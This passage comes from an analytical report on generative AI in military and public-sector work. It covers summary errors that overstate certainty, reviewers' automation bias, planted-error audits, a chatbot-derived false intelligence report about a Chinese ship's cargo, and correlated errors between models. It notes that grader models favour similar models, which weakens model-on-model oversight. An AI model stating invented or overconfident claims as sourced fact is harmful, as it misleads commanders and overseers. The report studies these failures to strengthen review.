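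Confidence expressed in words is harder to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* describes earlier research in which models turned words such as "likely" into numbers much as people do, but beliefs about whether the statement was true distorted the models' answers more than people's. An assistant summarising an analyst's judgement that an event is "unlikely" could therefore misreport it if the assistant's training text makes the event seem plausible. Belem and colleagues looked for a similar effect when models rewrote scientific findings, but found no meaningful link.

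Asking the assistant whether its own summary is too strong is not an independent check, because the same bias toward broad conclusions may affect both the summary and the assistant's assessment of it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated broad scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did.

### Why no single error rate fits every office

A model's hallucination rate depends on the task and the rules it is tested under. Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions and guesses correctly on one in ten of the others. If it has to answer every question, it gets 27 wrong. If it is allowed to decline, and does so on 20 of the 30 it can't reliably answer, it gets nine wrong, which is 9% of all the questions or 11% of the ones it answers.

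Now suppose the same model, with no further training, has to answer every question but can search for documents. If the search finds correct documents for 20 of the 30 questions whose answers it didn't learn in training, the model again gets nine wrong. If five of those 20 documents are out of date instead, it gets 14 wrong.

The definition of an error matters at least as much. *SciZoom* (2026) found contradictions between shorter and longer summaries of the same scientific paper in under 0.4% of cases, even with fairly small models. But a summary that changes "a call-up may be under way" to "a call-up is under way" does not contradict the original, so this test could miss the error that misled the commander.

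| Source | Material | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | News questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | News questions | A significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Summaries of medical abstracts, three models | A broader conclusion than the original | 26–73% |
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrases of scientific sentences | Any change in certainty | 38–64% |
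| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrases and simplified versions of radiology findings | Any change in certainty | 2–5% |
| *SciZoom* | Short and longer summaries of scientific papers | A contradiction | Under 0.4% |

The 2–5% in the table is a preliminary result, because the researchers had not fully tested their method on whole documents.

Many tests count any information that is not in the source as a hallucination, even if it is correct. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries of scientific news scored below the models' average on such a test, but did better once the researchers checked the added information against outside sources. An office would have to decide when to allow correct additions. A helpful definition may be welcome in a press briefing but could be a serious mistake in a summary of a witness statement.

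Few studies use military documents. Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* that an older version of Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well. But its suggestions for possible uses changed for no apparent reason when they repeated the same conversation on another day.

### Newer models and GenAI.mil

There is good evidence that newer assistants make fewer factual errors. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although the first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

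Progress on qualifiers is less clear. The best models still often change how certain a text sounds, even if they invent fewer facts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally did worse than older ones, but the newest models they tested date from early 2025. In Belem and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when it rewrote them as news, compared with 75% for the smaller and older Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed certainty about as often as the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano, but raised it in 15% of cases, compared with 23% for nano.

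An assistant can also be worse than an expert but better than the person who would otherwise write the summary, as the small British test of Copilot suggested. Liu and colleagues found that good human summaries are better than AI ones, but a tired clerk may not write a good one.

Constantin noted in June 2026 that the Pentagon had published no error rate for GenAI.mil, and none has come to light since. The office in charge of responsible AI may have had few people available to measure one. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

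The department could get a useful estimate of its error rate from a fairly small sample of its own work. If experts compared 400 routine memos with their sources and found mistakes in 20, the error rate would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A similar check of memos staff wrote without the assistant would show how many of those mistakes the assistant had added.

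## Why human reviewers miss errors

The usual safeguard against these errors is a person who reads the draft before it goes out. GenAI.mil reminds its users to double-check everything, and the infantry corporal who used it to write his company's procedures told DefenseScoop that proofreading and fact-checking were crucial. He is right, but people are bad at checking a machine that is usually correct, and they do worse when they have no source to check against or too many drafts to read.

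### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. If the officer with the travel memo tells her staff about the invented 14-day deadline, she acts on wrong information, which psychologists call an error of commission. If she doesn't notice that the memo leaves out bases with free canteens, she makes an error of omission.

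Researchers studied this in aviation and medicine long before chatbots existed. In a 2010 review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their attention. People monitoring several things concentrate on those most likely to go wrong, so they soon pay less attention to a reliable machine. Language models' fluent explanations also make their answers more believable.

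Suppose a reviewer reads ten AI-written drafts a day. If 5% contain a mistake and she catches 80% of those, she finds one every two and a half days on average. If a better model makes mistakes in 1% of drafts and she catches 40% of them, she finds one every 25 working days. After five weeks without finding anything, she has good reason to think the next draft is fine, and she will be right 99% of the time.

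People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he would not use GenAI.mil until someone specified which work it was for. A reviewer with the same attitude might replace an accurate figure with an outdated one she remembers.

### Wrong advice about aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

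People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better. The result for the most knowledgeable and experienced group also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

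In May 2025 the researchers ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the AI's advice was correct in about half of the trials. In trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

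Both groups apparently rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion much more common than automation bias, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say it covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, yet their totals are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If they included all those rounds, they counted participants who were already right as rejecting the advice. The rates for wrong advice would then be too low, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer as the AI.

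The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. The public did little better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Members of the public made almost no distinction. So some people adjust their trust to a tool's reported record, but GenAI.mil's users have no published error rate to go by.

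A reviewer of a memo usually reads the assistant's version first, so she has no answer of her own to compare it with. In this respect, her task is harder than that of the participants, who had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

### Errors in office work

Experiments with office tasks are closer to a ministry's work. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, ran a randomised trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurer's long annual report, and others analysed a large set of insurance data. Within each task, a randomly chosen group used an assistant built on GPT-4o.

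| Task | Score with / without the assistant | Average time with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a report | 2.21 / 1.89 out of 4 | 33 / 50 minutes |
| Data analysis | 32.3 / 36.5 out of 40 | 33.5 / 32.5 minutes |

Staff with the assistant scored higher on the report, partly because of how it was marked. Up to 35% of the staff without it answered certain questions with little more than "yes" or "no" and got a low mark for that. In the data task, staff with the assistant lost 7.7 points on average, more than double the 3.5 lost by the others. The others had a spreadsheet with ready-made summary tables, which may explain part of the difference. Staff also chose their own task, so the data group included many specialists. About a quarter of participants dropped out.

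The staff knew they were in a trial, and many reported checking the assistant's answers about the report against their own reading. But a third of the assistant's users who replied to a later survey had used its responses directly as their final answers.

An older experiment shows how much worse people can do with AI when a task is beyond the model. In 2023, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants for *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants worked about 25% faster and produced much better results. The researchers also set a business case, chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the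 right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it.

Current models may well solve that case, so the size of the drop is now mostly of historical interest, but the reason for it is still relevant. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that the limit of the model's ability was not obvious, and a consultant who has just had excellent help on one task has little reason to suspect the next answer.

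In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work every week for examples of how they had used it. Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). The odds that they said so were half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task.

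These findings are self-reported, and confidence in AI may not be what caused people to think less. Respondents probably trusted AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought. Still, several of the researchers work for Microsoft, and they had no commercial reason to find that trust in such tools is associated with less thought.

### No source and no time

A supervisor who signs the travel memo normally receives only the memo. She can spot clumsy sentences or contradictory dates, but she can't see that the regulation includes the word "normally" or an exception for free canteens. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 58 people described difficulty checking an AI's answer, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough.

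Eleven people said that checking was not part of their job. One wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to others on the team. This can work if they know that nobody has checked the text. In a headquarters, a drafter may skip the check because her supervisor will read the memo, while the supervisor assumes that she has already compared it with the regulation. Both their names are then on a memo that neither has checked against the regulation.

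Another 44 people said they lacked the time to think critically. One, a salesperson who could lose their job for missing a daily quota, had little room to "ponder over the result". Staff without quotas can face similar pressure if they are expected to produce more once drafting becomes quicker. A reviewer who has 12 minutes for each draft would have four if the number of drafts tripled and her total reviewing time stayed the same. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public sector workers in several countries, warns that rising expectations may be absorbing productivity gains, and advises employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as output.

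### When a better model lets more errors through

The effect of all this on the number of errors depends on three quantities:

**errors that pass = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

In this invented example, an office produces 1,000 drafts a month, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. The office then gets a better model, its reviewers become less careful, and finally it triples its output.

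| Situation | Drafts | Wrong | Caught | Passed | Share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 10 | 1.0% |
| Better model, less careful review | 1,000 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 | 0.6% |
| The same with triple the output | 3,000 | 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 | 0.6% |

The new model makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number that reach a reader falls by only 40%. When output triples, 80% more mistakes reach readers than with the old model. Each memo is still less likely to be wrong, but the organisation as a whole has more mistakes to find and correct. That may be worth it if the additional 2,000 drafts are useful, but not if people write them only because drafting now takes little effort.

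Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers of AI-drafted memos go from catching 80% of errors to catching 40%. The best support for a fall, though not for its size, comes from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. If reviewers still caught 80% of errors after output tripled, six would pass, fewer than the ten with the old model. They would have to catch 67% to keep the number at ten.

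### Training users

Governments mention training more than any other remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The cadets did better than the public, and West Point teaches all of them to work with AI. But Kahn and colleagues had no untrained group of cadets for comparison, and they accept that they can't prove the training made the difference. The cadets were also more likely to be studying science or engineering.

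Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could make a cautious beginner rely on AI too much, although they compared different people and did not follow anyone over time as they learned. The experiment with consultants tested training more directly. One of the two groups with GPT-4 also received an overview of how to write prompts, but neither group came close to the accuracy of the consultants without AI.

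Learning to write prompts may not help staff much with checking the answers. A more relevant course would give them 20 drafts from their own office, half with planted mistakes, and then show each person which mistakes they had missed. It would also have to reach frontline workers, who the multi-country survey found use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules. The survey recommends giving guidance through supervisors, induction and the tools themselves.

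The Pentagon may struggle to teach the force about AI. The Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times (2026) that the staff shortage in the responsible office could make this teaching harder.

### Checking each claim against its source

Asking an assistant to explain its answer can make people rely on it more. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the assistant answers a question about meal allowances, a link to the exact paragraph of the regulation should therefore help a reviewer more than three sentences of reasoning.

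In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 people described comparing an AI's answer with outside sources, but only 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. Maiya advises having experts review those sources but does not test how many errors this catches.

The time needed to check a draft depends on how many claims it contains and how long each takes to verify. A memo with 12 factual claims takes 12 minutes to check at one minute per claim, which leaves 66 of the 78 minutes that the assistant might save on drafting. An intelligence assessment with 60 claims takes two hours at two minutes per claim, which is more than the time saved.

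Claim-by-claim checking also works best on the tasks where the assistant is already most reliable. In the Irish trial, staff with the assistant did well on questions whose answers lay in one section of the report and worse on those that required information from throughout it. A reviewer can't check a conclusion drawn from the whole report by reading one paragraph. She also won't find omissions this way, because they leave no claim to check.

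### Planting errors

An office can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known mistakes to some drafts before review. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a method that an office could borrow, although the researchers were testing models as reviewers of scientific papers. They changed a number so that it contradicted a table, reversed a conclusion, or rewrote the description of a figure so that it no longer matched the figure. For intelligence summaries, an office should also delete a few qualifiers such as "may", because a missing qualifier is harder to spot than a contradiction.

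Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in 1,000 drafts and the reviewers find eight of them, along with four real ones. Their catch rate is 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. If real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones, the assistant made about 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 errors, or about one per 100 drafts, and the reviewers missed about six of them.

With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 20% to 65%. With 200, spread over several months, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. The planted errors also give reviewers more to find, since one draft in 33 now contains a mistake instead of one in 100. Someone has to keep an exact list of the planted errors and remove them all before the drafts go out.

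This is probably the most promising remedy for lost vigilance, but no published trial appears to have tested it on AI-drafted office documents.

### Forming a view first

Making people think before they see the AI's answer has better experimental support. Lee and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, who found that making people wait for the answer reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. *Trusting the Tool* reports the same benefit from asking people to decide first.

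People who answer before seeing the advice can still be misled by it. Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer first, and the young members of the public still followed wrong advice in about 18% of the trials where they received it. Since no group saw the advice before answering, the experiments can't show how much answering first helped.

Forming a view before reading the assistant's output may matter most when the work involves judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the model's. A procurement officer who ranks three bids before she reads the assistant's comparison will at least notice if it differs from her ranking. But she has to read the bids to rank them, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. For a routine memo, it is enough to spend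 two minutes listing the points to cover before reading the assistant's draft.

### A second model as checker

A second model can compare every sentence of a draft with its source without losing concentration as a human reviewer might. But it may share the first model's errors, and it can also rely too heavily on its inputs. *Trusting the Tool* applies the idea of automation bias to models that look for security flaws in code, and tests whether they rely too heavily on another program's assurances.

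Reviewers who use AI themselves may be less strict, as evidence from academic publishing suggests. Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, were AI-assisted. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that these reviews were slightly more lenient, and that papers that received one had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points for borderline papers. These figures are uncertain because the researchers inferred which reviews were AI-assisted.

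A second model can also make human reviewers less careful. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 40% of the ten errors in 1,000 drafts and miss six. Suppose a second model catches 30% of the errors, but reviewers who know it has checked the drafts catch only 10% of the rest. On average, 10 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 6.3 errors now get through, slightly more than before. If reviewers still caught 40% of the rest, the average would be 4.2. The software should therefore flag sentences that seem to lack support, and should not mark a draft as "checked".

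### Where review works

Review works best when the reviewer has the source, knows the subject and can settle a doubt in a few minutes. One nurse in Lee and colleagues' survey had used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics, and checked it against her hospital's guidelines. The pamphlet was short, and she had the training to understand both it and the guidelines.

It also helps if the reviewer will have to answer for a mistake. A pharmacist in the same survey double-checked a document for her professional record because an error could have led to her suspension. Of the 319 people surveyed, 116 mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for critical thinking. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability.

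Creating these conditions for every email takes a lot of staff time. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 drafts, they spend 167 hours. With the original model they caught 40 errors, or one for about every four hours of review. With the better model and a catch rate of 40%, they catch four, or one for about every 42 hours. A mistake in the memo about parking permits took two hours to fix, so reading every such memo takes far more time than it saves. A mistake in the assessment of the supply route wasted 200 hours, so it is still worth reviewing such assessments carefully. An office could check a random sample of its parking memos to see whether the error rate was rising, and spend most of the 167 hours checking assessments against the original reports.

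## How an error becomes a finished intelligence report

Intelligence agencies had rules for checking an assessment against its original sources long before they had chatbots. In the spring of 2026, those rules apparently failed to stop a false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo, and American military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the evidence more closely.

### The path of a report

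Collectors supply raw reporting, such as an intercepted phone call, a satellite image or an informant's story. An analyst compares it with what she already knows and drafts an assessment. A supervisor reviews the draft, other offices may have to agree to it, and someone with the necessary authority releases it to commanders or policymakers as finished intelligence. The report stays in a database, where other analysts find it and cite it in their own reports.

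People later in the reporting chain usually see less of the evidence. The analyst may have read the whole intercept, while her supervisor has read one paragraph of it and the commander one sentence about it. So the report itself has to show how good the evidence is.

Congress demanded common standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after US agencies had wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The main rules are now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, whose current version dates from 2015. It requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, explain how uncertain their judgements are, and separate their own conclusions from what the sources reported. It also sets percentage ranges for terms of likelihood, such as 1–5% for "almost no chance", 55–80% for "likely" and 95–99% for "almost certain".

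Analysts also have to consider alternative explanations, particularly for nuclear components, because many of them have other uses. In 2002 the CIA concluded that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets.

Directive 206, also from 2015, requires an analytic report to cite the reporting it relies on, describe anything that affects a source's reliability, and, where appropriate, sum up the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole. A reader with the right clearance can then look up the original reporting. The directives bind the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon applies the same tradecraft standards to its own all-source analysts.

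### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. According to the accounts of their report by Ynetnews and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, events went roughly as follows:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The United States was at war with Iran at the time.
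2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
5. The report circulated in the military.
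6. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft took off.
7. Officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Four of them described the episode. Schuler attributes the claim that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship to two of them, but Ynetnews attributes it to all four. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. Outsiders can't check whether the report was false, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the remark about war is an opinion about what China would have done.

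The main events probably happened much as CNN described them. Four people gave a fairly specific account and no official has publicly contradicted it, though official silence does not confirm it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate.

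CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot itself combined public sources with signals intelligence held by the government, which suggests it was connected to a classified database. The Indian Express, however, reports that the analyst fed both kinds of material to the chatbot. If the analyst pasted secret intercepts into a public chatbot, or even into GenAI.mil, that was also a spillage.

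A tool on a classified network is the more likely explanation, but it may not have been any more accurate. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

The analyst's question is not public either, and the right remedy depends on it. A question such as "Which nuclear components is this ship carrying?" would have made the model more likely to accept a false premise. If the question was neutral, the model may have misread a technical term in the manifest or drawn on an unreliable web page. Another possibility is that the first answer said the cargo "could be" nuclear-related, and the second use of AI removed "could be" when it put the finding into the standard format. Belem and colleagues found that models often make text sound more certain when they rewrite it.

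TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is not known which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts" with catching the mistake, but the other accounts mention only officials. Nobody has explained what led them to check the report.

### Which rule would have caught the error

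Someone could have stopped the false claim at several points by applying the two directives, or by simply opening the sources.

| Step | What CNN's sources described | Relevant rule | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reporting | Intelligence about the ship's manifest | 206: describe each source's reliability | Had anyone seen the cargo, or only a document that listed it? |
| Analysis | The chatbot identified the cargo | 203: separate reporting from judgement, and consider alternatives | Did any source call the cargo nuclear? What else could it be for? |
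| Drafting | AI put the finding into a standard format | 206: cite the reporting | Does the cited document support the claim about the cargo? |
| Review | Nothing public | Both directives | Has a second analyst opened the sources? |
| Release | The report circulated | 203: state the uncertainty | How likely is it that the cargo is nuclear, and how good is the evidence? |
| Use | Forces prepared to intercept the ship | None in the two directives | Has the commander's staff seen the original intelligence? |

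Separating reporting from judgement would probably have been the easiest way to catch the mistake. If neither the manifest nor the intercepts described the cargo as nuclear, the claim was an inference by the chatbot, and the report should have presented it as one. Any reader could then have asked who had made the inference and why. Learning that a chatbot had made it would not have proved it wrong, but would have been a good reason to show the manifest to someone who knew about centrifuges.

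The two directives may not have covered the document. Directive 206 applies to analysis, and although CNN's sources called the document a standard intelligence report, the US military also has standard formats for raw reporting. If the analyst used one of those formats, readers had even more reason to believe that a source had reported nuclear components.

A citation also helps catch errors only if someone opens the source. An assistant asked for a standard report can write a paragraph on the strengths of the sources, add "moderate confidence" and use the usual headings, even if nobody has assessed the sources. When analysts had to write these parts themselves, a report that contained them gave at least some evidence that someone had thought about them. Schuler reports that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

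Software could restore some of the lost value by taking citations directly from the database, so that the model can't invent them. Analysts could also write the paragraph on sources by hand. This would take perhaps ten minutes, and an analyst who can't write it probably hasn't read the sources.

According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several US officials told CNN that agencies use different tools and safety standards, and that no single standard covers how to verify AI-generated information. A new standard would help, but existing directives already rule out much of what apparently went wrong here. A claim needs a source whatever tool the analyst used, and a chatbot is a tool for processing sources, so citing it alone should never be enough.

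To the military's credit, somebody checked before anyone boarded the ship, but at the most expensive and dangerous stage. They probably checked because an armed operation gets far more attention than an ordinary report. One of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no numbers. A false sentence in a report that leads to no operation could go unnoticed for years.

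### A football match that never took place

A British police force made a similar mistake, and much more about it is public. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The intelligence West Midlands Police had given the group about the fans referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. On the supposed date, in November 2023, West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos.

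Craig Guildford, the chief constable, at first told MPs that his force had not used AI. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, explaining that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The Home Secretary told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in him, and he retired that month.

The invented match explains only part of the decision, and the police might well have recommended the ban without Copilot. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found other inaccuracies in their evidence and blamed confirmation bias, because the force had looked for material that supported a ban. An officer who already expects trouble has less reason to question a chatbot that gives another example of it.

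The claim followed much the same path as the one about the ship. An officer took it from Copilot and put it into a police document, and the advisory group received it as police intelligence. Readers of the document could not see that the claim came from Copilot, and apparently even the chief constable did not know.

British police have their own system for grading intelligence, based on how reliable the source is and how the source knows the information. An informant who saw a fight gets a different grade from one who heard about it in a pub. Copilot can't have seen a match, so an officer who graded its answer honestly would have had to mark it as information of unknown origin. The obvious next step would have been to check a fixture list for the match.

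That check would have taken about a minute and needed no clearance. Identifying a ship's cargo is much harder, since it may require secret reporting, specialist knowledge or a look inside the containers. Yet the error about the cargo came to light before the operation began, while the police corrected theirs only after the match at Aston Villa. The difficulty of a check seems to have mattered less than whether anyone had a strong reason to make it. The officials who stopped the interception had such a reason, since they were about to send armed people onto a Chinese ship.

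### Two reports from one source

An analyst who doubts a claim will usually look for a second report that supports it. This is good practice if the second report has its own evidence, but if it only repeats the first, the corroboration is false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 ships on a route carries nuclear components. Intelligence reports correctly flag 90% of the ships that do, but also wrongly flag 2% of harmless ships. Among 1,000 ships, about 20 harmless ones will get a report, as will the one real carrier in nine cases out of ten. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged ship carries components is:

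**(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%**

Under Directive 203, the right term for 4% is "almost no chance". If a second, independent report with the same error rates also flags the ship, the figure becomes:

**(0.001 × 0.9²) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.02²) ≈ 67%**

The right term is now "likely". The second report raises the odds so much because two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake about the same ship. Each report multiplies the odds by 45 (0.9 divided by 0.02).

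Now suppose the second report is an assistant's summary of the first. It will mention nuclear components whether or not they are on the ship, because the first report does, so it multiplies the odds by one and the chance stays at 4%. The commander has two reports in either case, and if the summary doesn't name its source, she can't tell whether the chance is 4% or 67%.

The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. If analysts already had good reasons to suspect this ship and put the chance that it carried nuclear components at one in 20, a single report would raise it to 70%. Nobody has said publicly whether the real ship was under suspicion before the analyst consulted the chatbot. A 4% chance may still justify following a ship or asking questions at its last port, although it is a poor reason for an armed boarding.

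Assistants can also produce more false alarms just by making checks faster. If checking a manifest takes half a day, an office will check the few ships it has reason to suspect. If it takes two minutes, the office may check all 1,000 and receive about 20 false alarms, each of which can become a professional-looking report.

False corroboration was a problem in intelligence work before AI. In 2000 and 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile germ-weapon factories in Iraq. Analysts knew that the reports all came from him, but their number and detail still helped make the story convincing.

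The news coverage of the Chinese ship could mislead in the same way. gCaptain, Ynetnews, the Hindustan Times and the Indian Express all published articles about it, but all four rely on CNN and its four sources. TechRadar's headline also exaggerated the story, describing a report of "nuclear arms on board" when CNN's sources had spoken of components for a weapons programme.

Assistants that search intelligence databases could make this problem worse. Once a false report is in the database, another analyst may ask the assistant about the same ship. The assistant retrieves the report, and the analyst writes that "recent reporting" confirms the nuclear cargo. Her report goes into the database too, so the next person who asks will find two reports. An agency that withdraws a report therefore also has to trace the summaries and assessments that used it, and correct them or remove them from the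 assistant's index.

The simplest protection is to count original sources instead of reports. Directive 206's citations allow this if every summary passes on the citations of the documents it summarises. Software could then trace the citations and show that three reports about a ship all depend on one intercept. The software would miss any claim that an analyst had copied from a chatbot without recording it, as happened in the West Midlands.

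### When different models make the same mistake

An analyst may instead put the question to a second model. GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, so she can easily ask all three on the unclassified network. Their agreement is better evidence than a copied report, but they are not fully independent because their developers train them on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four possible answers, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

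Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the fact that accurate models agree more often because they are more often right. Models that graded other models' answers also tended to favour models similar to themselves, which is a problem for an office that uses one model to check another.

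These studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, where people and models alike may tend to pick the same wrong answer. They also tested models older than those now on GenAI.mil. They are good evidence that models' errors overlap, but they don't show how often two current models would both misidentify the same cargo.

The earlier example can at least show how much the overlap matters. Suppose one assistant has flagged a ship and an analyst asks a second assistant. If the ship carries nuclear components, the second assistant flags it 90% of the time, as before. The table shows what happens when the two assistants' false alarms overlap.

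| Chance that the second assistant repeats a false alarm | Chance that the ship carries nuclear components if both flag it |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 67% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 90% (no new evidence) | 4% |

If the second assistant has even a 10% chance of repeating a false alarm, the value in the first row falls by more than half. If that chance is 50%, asking the second assistant raises the figure only from 4% to 7%, although the analyst will probably feel much surer than that.

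The same thing could happen between agencies. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises a commentary that warns of "synthetic consensus", in which the CIA, the State Department and the armed services appear to agree independently but all rely on the same models and overlapping data. American policymakers often consult several agencies because the agencies may disagree. The Energy Department experts' disagreement over Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, should have worried policymakers.

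Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there. The commentary also imagines an AI system that combines these estimates into a probability of 63.7%. This figure looks more precise, but the president could not tell from it why his advisers disagreed or which of them doubted a particular source.

Its author proposes designing AI to challenge decision-makers by producing the best competing explanations and separating facts from inferences. This fits Directive 203's rule on alternatives. The analyst in the ship case could have asked a chatbot for five ordinary uses of the material on the manifest and for evidence that would distinguish them from a nuclear one. A model is useful for this even if it makes mistakes, because she can dismiss a far-fetched suggestion in a minute. But if the list omits the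 right explanation, a second model may omit it too.

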